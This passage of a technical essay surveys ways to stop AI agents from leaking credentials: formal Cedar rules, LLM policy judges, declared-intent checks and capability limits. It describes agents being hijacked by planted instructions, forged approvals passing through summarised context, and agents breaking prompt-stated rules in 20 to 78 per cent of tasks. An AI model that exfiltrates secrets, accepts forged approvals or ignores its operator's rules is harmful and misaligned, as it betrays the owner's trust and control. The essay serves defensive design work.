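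As with the shoplifting question, a better encoder can't help if its input lacks the deciding fact. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, constructed 64 pairs of cases in which an agent summarises a contact's details. The text within each pair was identical, but an outside policy allowed one reply and forbade the other. A program given only the text got 64 of the 128 decisions right, and one that checked the policy got all 128. The construction guarantees this result, but real policies can create the same problem. For instance, the owner may have withdrawn the agent's authority that morning, while the agent's request stayed the same.

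### Four alternatives for the credential

| Approach | What it checks | How a leak could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Recorded facts, such as the destination | No rule covers the tool the agent uses |
| Direct reading | The text of the policies and the action | The model misreads them or accepts a forged approval |
| Declared intent | The action against rules, then against a stated purpose | The rules have a gap and the second check misses it |
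| Limits on effects | Whether the agent has the means to do it | The software holding the key has a flaw |

#### Rules over structured facts

Cedar is a language for writing authorisation rules that a program can check. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes the form of a Cedar rule, which permits or forbids an action by a given actor on a given object, with optional "when" and "unless" conditions. A simplified rule for the credential might read:

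> permit (owner's agent, transfer, owner's API key)
> when the destination is on the approved list and the owner has granted access
> unless the owner has suspended the agent

A system that denies anything no rule permits will allow the safe transfer and block the leak, however the agent words its request. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) specifies such a check, which returns allow, deny or escalate before each tool call without using a language model. The check denies the call if the agent's identity record has expired or the rules are unavailable.

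Many policies can be applied this way. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that explicit rules could enforce 74 per cent of them. Of those, 95 per cent needed only simple checks, such as checking, before an airline agent cancels a trip, whether the passenger has already flown part of it. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. Enforcing them with rules eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because being blocked led them to try something else.

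But someone has to write the rules first. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, and 85 per cent stated no requirements precise enough to verify. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, then added rules from an existing implementation. The resulting rules were tested on recorded runs of ordinary tasks, and they blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

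That figure could mean that the agents often broke the policy, that the rules were too strict, or both. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. A live agent could have done this after being blocked, but these agents' actions were recorded in advance. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered, not whether agents could still do useful work, and they warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protections off. Their Cedar rules also keep no record of earlier steps, so the operator needs a separate one to catch a leak spread over several actions.

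The translation of a written policy into formal rules can also be wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) guarantees enforcement only to the extent that the formal rules are accurate, and recommends checking that each written requirement has at least one rule. If a rule permitted "company destinations" instead of "approved secrets managers", a program that enforced it correctly would still let the agent post the key in a company chat room.

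#### A model that reads both texts

A language model can read the policy and the action together, without reducing either to a distance. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 10,939 examples. In some, they changed only a permission, condition or exception in the policy, and in others only the agent's behaviour. This teaches the model distinctions that distance tends to miss. For example, a failed attempt to send the key breaks a rule against trying to disclose it but not a rule against disclosing it.

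The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard classified 89.3 per cent of 1,000 test cases correctly. A model of the same size from the family Feng and colleagues started from, which judges fixed categories of harm, scored 59.0 per cent. The advantage is large, but the test cases came from the same collection as the training data. On another benchmark, DynaBench, AdaGuard scored 71.8 per cent and a rival, DynaGuard-8B, scored 80.1 per cent. DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1 per cent on AdaGuard's test. Neither model is accurate enough to be the only protection for a credential.

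*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) has a model quote the policy clause behind each suspected violation and then review its own finding. False alarms still add up over the calls in a run, as they do over many categories of harm. The runs the paper examines average about 15 calls.

Reading the text can't establish who wrote it. When an agent's history grows too long, a program may replace it with a summary that mixes the user's words with text from tools and attackers. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves a limit on any system that must judge approvals from such text alone:

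acceptance rate for genuine approvals − acceptance rate for forged ones ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference that any test of the text could achieve between its acceptance rates for genuine and forged approvals. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95 per cent of genuine approvals, it must accept at least 85 per cent of forged ones. A stronger model can't overcome this limit. The paper's remedy is to keep the user's own messages separate and use only those to decide what the agent may do.

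The system must also check that the action it executes is the one the model approved. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a model correctly judged that an action was permitted, but the action selected for execution had an extra full stop in its target's name, and the software rejected it. This was the only such failure in 480 test cases, but if an action sends a credential, a small change in the destination could send it to someone else.

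#### Declared intent

An operator can also require a stated purpose before the agent acts. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes that a responsible person write the purpose. This statement includes a goal in plain language, rules that a program can check, guidance for difficult cases, an expiry date and a named person to handle escalations. The program checks the rules first. If they allow the action, a language model compares it with the goal and the guidance. The model can change "allow" to "escalate" or "deny", but it can't overturn a refusal.

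The rules would stop a transfer to an outsider immediately. The language model might catch a subtler problem, such as storing the key in an approved secrets manager but in a folder the whole company can read. Because the model can only make the decision stricter, an attacker who deceives it still can't do anything the rules forbid. Haryanto's position paper reports no tests, so it gives no evidence about how often the model would block legitimate work.

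*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft technical standard, has the agent state its goal, reasons and confidence before each action, and the rules can take these into account. Afterwards, the system checks that the action matched the declaration and alerts a person if it did not. An agent misled by a planted instruction could declare that it was sending the key to a certain address as a backup. The action would match the declaration even though the stated purpose was false. The agent also reports its own confidence, so the declaration is more useful as a record for investigators than as proof of intent.

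#### Limits on effects

Another approach is to make the leak impossible, whatever the agent intends. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which an agent must list the operations it needs before it starts. If the list doesn't include network access, the agent's environment contains no function for using the network. A separate gateway holds passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has a copy to send.

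In such a system, the safe transfer could be a single operation that makes the gateway store the key in an approved secrets manager. The agent would have no operation for sending the key to anyone else. A hijacked agent could still misuse the operations it has, for example by reading a confidential document, summarising it and sending the summary through an approved channel. The design therefore also tracks where data came from and requires human approval for high-risk actions. The design is a proposal without experimental results, and existing software would need changes to run inside the agent's environment.

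Removing an agent's ability to leak a key works well because the agent rarely needs a copy of the key. This approach works less well for an agent whose job is to write to customers, since the same email function can send a proper reply or a confidential figure. Such an agent still needs rules about recipients and a model or a person to judge the content of its emails.

### Where vectors could still help

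Vectors could still help find the policies that a rule checker, language model or person should examine. Word overlap beat them in Nguy's fourth study, but the test favoured word matching because the synthetic policies and actions contained prepared terms that linked them. If an employee writes "vault" and the policy says "secrets manager", a word search would be more likely to miss the policy than a good encoder. Using both methods and examining every policy that either finds would reduce the risk of missing a relevant policy.

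Even a small share of missed policies matters. If three policies govern an action and the search has an independent 96.8 per cent chance of finding each, it finds all three only about 91 per cent of the time, and a policy it misses could be the ban on disclosing credentials. The operator should therefore apply the most important prohibitions to every action without searching for them, and use vectors to find additional policies. When testing the search, the operator should count missed prohibitions separately, because the average can be high even when the search misses some of them.
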